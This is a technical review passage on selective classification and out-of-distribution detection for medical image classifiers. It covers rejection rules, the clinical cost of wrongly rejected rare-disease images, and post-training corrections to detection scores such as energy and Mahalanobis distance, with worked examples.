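Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to a known class. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop this assumption. Selective classification is the standard name for letting a classifier reject inputs that it would probably get wrong, and they combine it with outlier detection. Their system tries to minimise

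$$(1-c)\,P_{\text{known}}(\text{accepted and wrongly named}) + c\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

while it rejects no more than a fixed share of all inputs. The two probabilities are rates among known-class inputs and among outliers, and *c* is the weight on missed outliers. In the invented clinic, the stricter threshold rejects 580 of 10,200 inputs, so it would fit a limit of 5.7%.

The best classifier still names the most probable known class. For an input *x*, let *P(x)* be the probability of that class if *x* belongs to a known class, and let *g(x)* be the density of *x* among outliers divided by its density among known-class inputs. The optimal system rejects *x* when

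$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-P(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the weight on rejecting a known-class input and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the weight on accepting an outlier. With $c_{\text{out}}=0$, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If the two weights add up to one, it depends only on the ratio *g*, not on the classifier's uncertainty. Between these two cases, an input can be rejected because its class is unclear, because it looks like an outlier, or because of a combination of the two.

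Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a version of this rule that makes the effect of outlier prevalence explicit. If a wrong name for a known disease costs 1, rejecting a known-class input costs *k*, and missing an outlier costs *m* more than catching it, the system should reject when

$$(1-P(x)) + m\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > k$$

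With the Google penalties, *k* is 0.5 and *m* is 1. Suppose an image's most probable disease has a 90% probability among the known classes, and the image is three times as typical of outliers as of known-class images. In the clinic with 200 outliers per 10,000 known-class images, the left side is 0.10 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.16, so the system should accept the image. With 2,500 outliers, it is 0.10 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.85, so the system should reject the same image. This formula is another form of the rule that the previous section derived from Google's penalties.

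A clinic may not know its share of outliers or how heavily to weigh each kind of error. Franc and colleagues suggest that it instead set a minimum retention and a maximum share of missed outliers, then minimise errors on the known-class inputs that pass. The best system again adds the classifier's uncertainty to a multiple of *g*. But the minimum retention applies to all known classes together, so a 95% minimum still allows the system to reject every case of a disease that makes up 5% of known-class inputs.

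### Where thresholding an ordinary score fails

The largest softmax share estimates *P(x)* but contains no separate estimate of *g(x)*. Two images can therefore have the same softmax share and need opposite decisions. Suppose a classifier knows melanoma, moles and benign keratosis, and a clinic also sees a fourth disease. The true probabilities for two images are:

| | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Fourth disease |
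|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 72% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Image B | 8% | 1% | 1% | 90% |

A perfect classifier for the three known diseases gives both images an 80% share for melanoma, because it leaves out the probability that an image shows something else. No threshold on that share can accept image A and reject image B.

Narasimhan and colleagues simulate a worse case with four classes, one of which they withhold from training. The withheld points get higher softmax shares and higher raw outputs than the known ones. No threshold on either score would catch most of the withheld points without also rejecting many known ones.

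### Estimating the rule from data

Nobody knows the exact probabilities in the optimal rule, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace them with estimates, an approach called plug-in estimation. Their simpler version needs training data only from the known classes. It uses the largest softmax probability for *P(x)* and an existing detector's score for *g(x)*, then combines them according to the rule.

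The other version also trains on unlabelled inputs from use, which contain both known classes and outliers. One part of the network learns the known classes, and another learns to distinguish known-class training images from the unlabelled mixture. This second part estimates how much more common an image is in the mixture than among known-class images. If a share *a* of the mixture is from known classes and this ratio is *t*, then

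$$g(x) = \frac{t-a}{1-a}$$

For example, if 90% of the mixture comes from known classes and an image is 1.9 times as common there as in the known-class data, it is (1.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 10 times as common among outliers as among known classes. The method estimates *a* from a small set of images known to contain no outliers.

The researchers tested these estimators on benchmarks of everyday photographs. They set *c* to 0.75 and averaged the combined error over all rejection rates, so lower numbers are better. The table compares three methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object, with photographs of house numbers as outliers. SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies two scores that the optimal rule adds.

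| Outliers in the test set | Largest softmax share | SIRC | Plug-in estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 |
| 75% | 0.488 | 0.442 | 0.378 |
| 99% | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.719 |

Combining the scores properly helps a lot when the test set contains many inputs of both kinds, but the gain disappears when outliers make up 1% of the set. A clinic with as few outliers as the hypothetical one may therefore gain little from the new rule, at least on this measure.

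The method works only if the estimates are good. When the training and test outliers were of the same kind, the version that uses unlabelled data scored 0.199 on photographs of places, compared with 0.318 for the best version without it (lower is better). But when the training outliers were random photographs and the test outliers were house numbers, it scored 0.289, well behind the simpler version's 0.205. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the simpler version had the best score on five of eight outlier sets. On one of the other three, it scored 0.378, worse than the plain softmax share's 0.325.

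Unlabelled inputs from deployment can be worth collecting despite this risk. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method can reliably learn the best rejection rule from known-class data alone unless it makes assumptions about the data. For example, two clinics could have identical known-class data but need different rules because they receive different outliers.

The published results for the plug-in estimators are totals over all classes, so they are weak evidence of how the estimators perform on rare diseases. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that improving overall accuracy may worsen results for smaller groups, and suggest testing for this.

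### Moving along the trade-off or shifting it

Lowering a global threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks images. The hypothetical clinic recovers 40 rare cases but also misses 40 more outliers, because those outliers score as high as the rare cases. To do better, the clinic needs a new score that ranks the rare cases above the outliers, or more information about each image.

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) offers evidence that a better score can help both rare and common classes. In separate tests on rare and common classes, the paper's method, AdaptOD, separated known images from outliers better than two earlier methods did.

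Adding a second score can also reduce errors even when it doesn't change the AUROC. In a simulation by Franc and colleagues, two detectors both had an AUROC of 88%. Each had to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and no more than 20% of outliers. The error rate among accepted known-class inputs was 15.7% with the detector that used one score and 13.3% with the detector that combined two.

The classifier's own guess is also useful. Suppose the invented clinic keeps the strict threshold but lets a flagged image through if the classifier's first choice is the rare disease. If this exception applies to 40 of the 60 rejected rare cases, 20 of the 440 rejected common cases and 10 of the 80 caught outliers, the detector lets through 80 rare cases, as many as with the looser threshold, but misses 130 outliers instead of 160. The 40 recovered cases are also correctly classified, so end-to-end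 recall rises to 72%. But 30 more people without the rare disease are told that they have it, and the other 420 common cases stay flagged.

*LoGex* (2024) tests class-specific information on the task of finding extremely rare tissue classes among common ones in microscope images. The best-performing score was the sum of the classifier's probabilities for the rare classes. Detecting a rare image is still easier than identifying its class. A classifier with standard training separated rare from common tissue with an AUROC of 95%, but its average recall over the rare classes was only 44%.

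An exception for rare diseases works only if the classifier seldom labels outliers as those diseases. Results from Liu, Fu and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because most of the outliers their detectors missed were labelled as common classes. A disease missing from the training data would still get through if it closely resembled the rare one.

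## What a wrongful rejection costs

In practice, the harm of a wrongful rejection depends on what the system does with the flagged image and whether anyone follows up, though the formulas in the previous section treated it as a known number.

Suppose a skin classifier has the rare cancer angiosarcoma among its known classes. A family doctor uploads a clear photograph of one. The classifier would name the cancer correctly, but the detector flags the image. The four responses from the first section lead to different outcomes:

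| Response | What happens next | Main risk for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the image and ask for another | The doctor photographs the same unusual lesion again | The system refuses again, and the doctor blames the camera |
| Hide the label | The doctor makes a diagnosis without help | The doctor takes the missing label to mean that nothing is wrong |
| Send the case to an expert | A dermatologist looks at the photograph | The case waits in a queue or gets a hurried look |
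| Show the label with a warning | The doctor sees "angiosarcoma" and a note that the image looks unfamiliar | The doctor believes the note and ignores the label |

Only the last response gives the doctor the disease's correct name straight away, but it also gives a wrong name for every patient whose disease isn't on the list.

### Refusing the image

A new photograph helps if the first one was blurred, but it may not help if the disease itself looks unusual. In the invented clinic from the previous section, the stricter threshold rejected 60 of 100 rare-disease images. If poor photographs caused those rejections, and each attempt had the same 60% chance of being rejected, about 22 patients would still have no answer after three attempts. All 60 would still have no answer if the appearance of the disease caused the rejections.

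The field evidence on refusals comes from a Google system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage from diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to take photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system refused any photograph below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article on the study.

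Staff told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the appointment unnecessary. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the image.

In response, the researchers had eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and the automatic referrals stopped (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede reports less unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

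The harm these accounts document is inconvenience and wasted effort. It's plausible that some patients never made the second trip and lost sight as a result, but the accounts don't show this. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in a national screening programme, doesn't settle this either. It reports 2,412 referrals (31.5%), but doesn't separate referrals for ungradable images from those for eye disease or poor eyesight.

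The Thai system filtered images by quality, not by whether they showed an unfamiliar disease. A patient turned away by an outlier detector would face the same journey, but the study can't show how often such a patient would have a rare disease.

### A filter designed to protect access

*Beyond Blur* (Engel, 2026) presents a filter that checks whether the skin photographs patients take with their phones are good enough for a dermatologist to assess the case remotely. A neural network grades how clearly each photograph shows the fine lines on the skin's surface, and a simple statistical model combines the grades from up to three photographs.

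Engel argues that rejecting a usable case may restrict a patient's access to care, while passing a poor one mainly wastes a physician's time. He therefore chose the strictest threshold that kept at least 90% of usable cases. Three dermatologists had judged each case in the two evaluation sets, and the counts below follow from his results:

| | Dermatologists disagreed (331 cases) | Dermatologists agreed (357 cases) |
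|---|---|---|
| Usable cases that passed | 208 of 231 (90.0%) | 294 of 312 (94.2%) |
| Unusable cases that the filter stopped | 50 of 100 (50.0%) | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Usable cases among the rejections | 23 of 73 (32%) | 18 of 56 (32%) |

On the harder set, half the unusable cases still reached the dermatologist. Engel attributes much of this to disagreement among the dermatologists. That is reasonable, since in each of those cases one of the three had voted the other way. But even on the easier set, about a third of the rejections were mistakes.

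The harm from a wrongful rejection depends on when the patient finds out. The network takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an iPhone 12 mini, so the phone can prompt the patient for a better photograph while they are still using it. Retaking the photograph takes a minute and avoids another trip. But the test used archived photographs, so it doesn't show how many people would try again.

The 90% target applies to all usable cases together, and the filter could retain a smaller share of rare-disease cases. Engel notes that skin disorders visibly change the fine lines that the filter looks for. A disease that erases those lines might make a sharp photograph look out of focus to the filter, and retaking it wouldn't help. A developer would need retention figures for each disease to find out whether this happens.

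### Hiding the label

Simulations of systems that hide doubtful predictions often assume that when a prediction is hidden, a doctor will decide as if the software didn't exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians. Most were hospital physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

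Each participant assessed nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and saw a chest X-ray and laboratory results for each. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing, then chose treatments. A patient could have all three conditions or none.

Participants handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, 125 of them saw all of a model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw a version that hid some predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers chose the hidden predictions by hand, so that the quality of a detector wouldn't affect the results. Across the study's 45 cases the model made 135 predictions, and the researchers picked 28 on which its average accuracy was only 10%. The results for those 28 were:

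| | No AI | All predictions shown | Poor predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Condition missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the poor predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its original level. Missed treatment stayed high, at 42% compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the researchers don't mark that rise as significant. The study is therefore better evidence that hidden predictions lead to undertreatment than that they lead to missed diagnoses.

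The reason clinicians treated less is uncertain. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a hidden prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The figures fit this explanation, because clinicians also made fewer false diagnoses when the prediction was hidden. But the study didn't test it, and every participant in that group first had to correctly answer a question checking that they understood a deferral as no evidence either way.

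Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. If so, the result may not carry over to an outlier detector, which would normally hide all of the classifier's output for an image. They mention an earlier wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues in which the software showed either its full output or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from an inaccurate model.

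Experience with such tools may also matter. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatment rose from 30% to 43% when the system hid predictions, while among those who had, it rose from 35% to 37%. The comparison was exploratory and had no significance tests, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

The doctor with the angiosarcoma patient is worse off than these clinicians because the hidden label was correct. On the 107 predictions that the model mostly got right, seeing its output raised clinicians' treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%. A wrongful rejection removes that help and might also make the doctor less likely to act. No clinician in the study faced quite this situation, since the three conditions are common and most of the hidden predictions were wrong. The clinicians also always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness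 may have affected the comparison. Their decisions were made on paper, so their errors could not harm a patient.

### Sending the case to an expert

If a good dermatologist sees every flagged image promptly, a wrongful rejection can even help the patient. In the invented clinic, the classifier correctly names 80% of the rare-disease images that reach it. Suppose an expert reviews the rejected ones:

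| Share of rare cases the expert names correctly | Correct diagnoses per 100 at the 95% threshold | Correct diagnoses per 100 at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92 | 84 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 60% | 68 | 76 |

The stricter threshold sends 60 of the 100 patients to the expert, and the looser one sends 20. Referring more patients helps as long as the expert is better than the classifier at recognising the disease. If nobody reviews the referred patients, the stricter threshold yields 32 correct diagnoses and the looser one yields 64.

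The table doesn't account for delay. Before Google's system arrived, nurses in the Thai clinics emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got answers one to two weeks later. They sometimes sent worrying photographs by instant message, but usually still waited days. A patient with a harmless growth can wait that long, but for angiosarcoma even a short delay could be serious. The reviewer can't use the detector's score to identify which flagged images are urgent.

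Stricter thresholds also make the queue longer. In the invented clinic, the 95% threshold flags 580 images, which would take a dermatologist 29 hours to review at three minutes each, while the 99% threshold flags 140, which would take 7 hours. If the clinic can't spare 29 hours, cases pile up, and the rare ones wait with the rest.

Reviewers may also become less careful after many unhelpful flags, a problem known as alert fatigue. About three-quarters of the 580 flagged images show common diseases that the classifier already knows, so a reviewer might come to expect nothing unusual. If the reviewer then recognised only 60% of the rare cases instead of 100%, the stricter threshold would become worse than the looser one.

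This is plausible, but the Thai study and the one by Jabbour and colleagues offer only hints of it. The Thai nurses were frustrated by rejections they disagreed with. In the American study, clinicians' average difficulty rating on a four-point scale rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 when the system hid predictions. Each clinician saw only nine cases, so they had little chance to get tired of the message.

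Having experts read every input avoids relying on flags. In the national screening programme, regional retina specialists checked each image as a safety measure. That protects patients from the detector's mistakes, but it saves the specialists no reading. A later section covers review schemes that recover rare cases with less work.

### Showing a label that may be wrong

A system can also show the doctor its answer with a warning not to rely on it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies software that ranks possible rare diseases from a patient's symptoms and other findings. When confidence is low, the software stops recommending its first suggestion but still shows the other candidates. A doctor who sees angiosarcoma anywhere on such a list has a reason to order a biopsy.

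The danger is to patients whose disease isn't on the classifier's list. If a classifier that wasn't trained on tinea labels a case of it as eczema, the doctor may prescribe a steroid cream that makes it worse. False labels can also frighten people, especially when they name a cancer, as they often did in the 2019 skin competition. Jiang and colleagues say that a confident error in rare-disease diagnosis can lead to unnecessary testing and counselling, but that a system that abstains too often is unhelpful.

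Jabbour and colleagues found direct evidence that wrong predictions mislead clinicians. When shown the 28 poor predictions, clinicians gave treatment in 55% of the cases that did not need it, compared with 40% without AI. They also missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, and about as many as the group with hidden predictions, so hiding the poor predictions was the better policy overall.

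Those predictions came without a warning, however. The study compares showing a wrong answer with hiding it, and doesn't test whether clinicians would have ignored a wrong answer marked as unreliable. When a detector wrongly rejects a case of a rare disease, the doctor would have to take the label seriously despite the warning. The same message can't produce both reactions, so a developer should test it on correct labels for rare diseases as well as on wrong labels for outliers.

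### Why the same threshold costs some groups more

To explain why rejecting uncertain predictions can leave the worst group behind, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. For a classifier with two classes, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability of the class it chose. At a probability of 50%, the confidence is 0, and at 88% it is about 1. A correct answer at 88% therefore has a margin of 1, and a wrong one has a margin of −1.

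With a confidence threshold τ, the system gives the correct answers with margins of at least τ and the wrong answers with margins of −τ or lower. It abstains on everything in between. If *M* is the margin of a random input, accuracy on the answered inputs is

$$\frac{P(M\ge\tau)}{P(M\ge\tau)+P(M\le-\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold removes correct and wrong answers from the middle outwards. Whether this helps a group depends on which kind runs out faster. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with the same spread (a standard deviation of 1) but different averages, and the threshold is 1:

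| Average margin | Accuracy with no rejections | Accuracy after rejections | Share answered | Correct answers per 100 patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% | 84, then 50 |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% | 60, then 23 |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% | 40, then 11 |

The first two groups both become more accurate, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. The third group becomes less accurate, because a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones is confident enough to be accepted. If 90% of patients belong to the first group and 10% to the third, average accuracy still rises from 80% to 91%.

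Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric curves whose left half meets a condition on its shape, as it does in bell curves. As the threshold rises, a group's accuracy rises steadily if it started above 50% and falls steadily if it started below.

The last column matters most to patients. The second group's measured accuracy improves, but the number of its patients who get a correct answer falls by more than 60%, compared with about 40% in the first group.

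The margin distributions in the five real datasets were less regular than bell curves. In the worst groups, they were consistently shifted towards negative values, with many confident errors. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates confidence by repeating a prediction with random parts of the network switched off, gave similar results, so the disparity wasn't peculiar to softmax confidence.

Rejecting uncertain predictions did improve accuracy in every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate on all groups. They used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

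The method needs a group label for each training example. For a rare known class, the class label can serve as the group label, so a developer could try the method there. The experiments didn't test it on rare diseases, however. For a hidden subtype, such as a collapsed lung without a chest drain, someone would first have to find and label the cases.

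## Why detection scores misread rare classes, and corrections after training

Many detection scores come out lower for rare classes, so a single threshold tends to reject images of rare diseases more often than images of common ones. Developers can sometimes correct the score without retraining the classifier, but the correction depends on how the score works. Energy and the largest softmax probability use only the classifier's outputs, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance measure how far an image lies from the training images.

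### The largest softmax share

The simplest score is the share of the most probable class:

$$S(x)=\max_c p_c$$

This score also drops when the classifier is unsure which of two known classes an input belongs to (see the first section). In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) give this as a possible reason why the score works poorly on large image collections, where many classes look alike.

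Uneven class sizes make the problem worse. If the classifier's probabilities are exact, then

$$p_c=\frac{\pi_c\,P(x\mid c)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(x\mid j)}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images that belong to class *c*, and $P(x\mid c)$ measures how typical the image is of that class. Suppose 99% of the training images show a common disease and 1% show a rare one:

| Image | Common disease | Rare disease | Score | Score after correction |
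|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times as typical of the common disease | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 99 times as typical of the rare disease | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Outlier, equally typical of both | 99% | 1% | 99% | 50% |

The second image is a clear example of the rare disease, but it scores 50%, the lowest score possible with two classes, because the disease's low frequency cancels out the visual evidence. The outlier scores 99% only because one class is much more common, so any threshold that accepts the rare image also accepts the outlier.

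The last column shows the score after dividing each softmax share by $\pi_c$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Subtracting $\log \pi_c$ from each raw number before the softmax has the same effect. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) describes a version that Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help classifiers name rare classes. This version subtracts $\tau \log \pi_c$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. A developer needs only the class counts from the training set.

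The correction can't make up for features the network never learned. If all thirty training images of a disease show its early stage, the network may not recognise the late stage. Some training methods already build the same adjustment into the loss, so subtracting $\log \pi_c$ after training may apply the correction twice.

### Energy

Softmax discards the overall size of the raw numbers, as the carpet photograph in the first section showed. Energy keeps it. With higher values meaning more like the known classes, the score is

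$$S(x)=T\log\sum_c e^{z_c/T}$$

where the constant *T* is often 1. The skin photograph with raw numbers 2, 0 and 0 scores 2.24, and the carpet with −8, −10 and −10 scores −7.76. Both had a largest softmax share of 79%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, finds that energy improves on the softmax score without any retraining.

Energy is still vulnerable to uneven class sizes. The last layer of a classifier stores a list of weights for each class and multiplies them with the image's features to get the raw number for that class. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* cites a 2020 finding by Kang and colleagues that common classes end up with larger weights than rare ones. Suppose an image from a common class and an image from a rare class match their classes equally well, but the rare class has weights half as large. If the common image gets a raw number of 8, the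 rare one gets 4. With two other classes at 0, their energies are about 8.0 and 4.0, so the rare image looks less familiar only because its class has smaller weights.

Uneven training can also squeeze the weights of several rare classes into one direction, which *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes as "minority collapse". The network then gives two rare diseases almost the same raw number for every image. If the raw numbers change from 0, 4 and 0 to 0, 4 and 4, the largest softmax share falls from 96% to just under 50%, while energy rises slightly, from 4.0 to 4.7. Energy is therefore the safer score here, although the classifier still can't tell the two diseases apart.

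### Correcting output scores for class frequency

*TriScore* (2026) removes persistent differences between classes by subtracting each class's average raw number, measured on known-class images, before it computes energy. A developer could also subtract $\log \pi_c$, as in the softmax correction. But a fixed adjustment applies to every image, including outliers. Here are three invented images from a classifier with training shares of 99% and 1%:

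| Image | Raw numbers (common, rare) | Energy | Energy after subtracting $\log \pi_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 5, 0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Rare disease | 1, 3 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Outlier | 2, 1 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The correction widens the score gap between the rare image and the outlier from 0.8 to 2.0, but it also puts the outlier's score above the common image's. A correction that helps with rare images can therefore make the detector worse on common ones.

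*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) proves a related limit for choosing among known classes. If some images need the balance between two classes shifted one way and others need the opposite shift, no fixed per-class adjustment can correct every image.

In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that an outlier's softmax shares should match the class frequencies, as they do for the outlier in the softmax example. Common scores assume equal shares for every class. The paper's proof assumes that an outlier's appearance carries no information about the known classes. That may be roughly true of a carpet photographed for a skin classifier, but it is doubtful for near outliers. For example, a disease that resembles melanoma but was not in the training data will probably raise the melanoma share.

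They correct the softmax score by subtracting the class frequencies:

$$S(x)=\max_c\,(p_c-\pi_c)$$

For energy and some other scores, they multiply the original score by

$$1-\cos(p,\pi)$$

where the cosine measures how similar the list of softmax shares is to the list of class frequencies. The cosine is 1 if the two lists match, so an image whose shares simply repeat the class frequencies scores zero.

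They tested both corrections on an uneven training set drawn from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The outliers were pictures from four other collections, including plants and animals, scenes and textures. ODIN is a softmax score that first divides the raw numbers by a large constant, and GradNorm is based on how strongly the network's weights affect the gap between its softmax shares and equal shares. For GradNorm, they replaced the equal shares with the class frequencies. The averages were:

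| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 60.0% | 60.7% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| ODIN | 60.7% | 77.7% | 95.5% | 72.7% |
| Energy | 59.9% | 73.0% | 95.3% | 78.8% |
| GradNorm | 71.3% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 70.1% |

The plain softmax score barely improved, which makes sense because the average frequency across 1,000 classes is 0.1%, and subtracting that from a predicted probability of 40% changes almost nothing. The other corrections helped a lot, though even the best one missed about 70% of outliers at the usual threshold.

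Uneven class sizes seem to cause much of the original weakness. When Jiang and colleagues trained on a balanced set with the same total number of images, all four uncorrected scores did much better. The corrections also helped networks trained with methods designed for uneven data, so those methods evidently hadn't removed the whole problem.

### The bias term of the NeurIPS 2024 study

In their 2024 study of detection on uneven data, Liu and colleagues derive a correction for detectors that estimate the probability that an image belongs to any known class. Let $P(\text{known}\mid x)$ be the estimate from uneven data and $P_{\text{bal}}(\text{known}\mid x)$ the estimate that equally common classes would give. Then

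$$P_{\text{bal}}(\text{known}\mid x)=\beta(x)\,P(\text{known}\mid x)$$

$$\beta(x)=\sum_c \gamma_c(x)\,\frac{p_c}{\pi_c}$$

The bias term β is large when the classifier favours a rare class, because β divides that class's share by a small frequency. The factor γ accounts for differences between how each class looks in the uneven data and how it would look in balanced data. Without such differences, γ is one divided by the number of classes.

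Suppose 90% of a classifier's training images show moles and 10% show dermatofibromas, and γ is ½. A true dermatofibroma gets a dermatofibroma share of 80%, but the detector gives it only a 20% chance of belonging to a known class. The correction is

$$\beta=\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}+\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)=4.1$$

which raises the estimate from 20% to 82%. An outlier with a mole share of 95% and an original estimate of 60% has a β of 0.78, so its estimate falls to 47%. At a threshold of 50%, the detector would have got both images wrong before the correction and gets both right after it.

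It would fail on an outlier that the classifier mistakes for a dermatofibroma. With the same 80% share, an original estimate of 15% would rise to 62%, and the outlier would pass. Liu and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because classifiers tend to label outliers as common classes.

They tested the correction on CIFAR-10-LT, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. Their detector had already learned from outlier examples:

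| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06% | 33.39% |
| After training, same γ for every class | 90.34% | 32.10% |
| After training, different γ for each class | 90.86% | 30.80% |
| Correction built into training | 92.23% | 29.95% |

The simplest version needs only class counts but raises AUROC by just 0.28 points. The version in the third row takes its γ values from a curve fitted to the values another model learned, so it still requires training that model. The learned γ values were lower for rare classes, which means that class frequencies alone overstate how much correction rare classes need.

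Building the correction into training worked better, particularly on a harder benchmark drawn from ImageNet. When Liu and colleagues added the correction to PASCL, a training method that the next section covers, AUROC rose from 68.00% to 74.69%.

### Mahalanobis distance

Output scores also miss any difference in an image's features that the classifier's last layer discards. With 512 features and three classes, the features can change in at least 509 independent directions without changing the raw class scores, so the softmax and energy scores stay the same too. Distance scores can reflect these changes because they are computed directly from the features.

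Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a cloud of points and measures distance relative to the cloud's spread. For an image with features *h*, the score is

$$S(x)=-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class *c*, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ describes the class's spread in every direction. A deviation of 3 counts as a squared distance of 9 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 where it is 3.

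A rare class has too few images to measure that spread. A class with *n* training images gives a covariance matrix of rank at most *n* − 1, so ten images show variation in at most nine directions. With 512 features, the measured spread in the other 503 or more directions is zero. The formula divides by the spread, so developers usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Any deviation in one of those directions still produces a very large distance, even if it is normal for the disease.

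Few images also give an inaccurate class average. Even if a developer knew the true spread, a new image's squared distance from an average of *n* images would be larger by a factor of 1 + 1/*n*, on average, than its squared distance from the true average. Suppose the features follow bell curves in 512 independent directions, and the threshold keeps 95% of a very large class. Retention for smaller classes would be:

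| Training images in the class | Retention |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 5 | 10% |

Small errors in each of 512 directions add up to a large total error. Real features vary mostly in fewer directions, so the total error should be smaller in practice. With 50 directions, a class with five images would keep 75%.

### Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis

In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) try to correct Mahalanobis distance without retraining the classifier. Besides the covariance problem, they found that feature vectors from rare classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those from common classes in the models they examined. Raw distance therefore depends on how often an image's class appeared in training as well as on what the image shows.

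Their method, Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM), works as follows:

1. Run all training images through the trained network and collect their feature vectors.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1 and differ only in direction.
3. Average the scaled vectors of each class to get one centre per class.
4. Combine the deviations of all images from their own class centres into a single covariance matrix, and add a small constant λ to the spread in every direction.
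5. Scale a new image's vector to length 1 and measure its Mahalanobis distance to each centre. The nearest centre determines the score.

With *N* training images, *K* classes and scaled vectors *z*, the shared covariance is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}+\lambda I$$

For a small illustration, take a rare class with two training images and only two features, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5). The two points differ only along one diagonal, so the class has no measured spread along the other. Let the constant λ be 0.01. For HPM, suppose the shared covariance comes to 0.03 in every direction, including λ. The table gives distances to this class alone:

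| | New image of the rare disease | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (4.8, 3.6) | (4.5, 2.5) |
| Squared distance, raw Mahalanobis | 98.7 | 2.0 |
| Features scaled to length 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.87, 0.49) |
| Squared distance, HPM | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The new rare image's vector points in the same direction as that of one of the training images but is 20% longer. Its squared raw Mahalanobis distance is about fifty times the outlier's, because the two training vectors have the same length and the distance is therefore computed as if length never varied. HPM removes length and correctly ranks the rare image as closer than the outlier.

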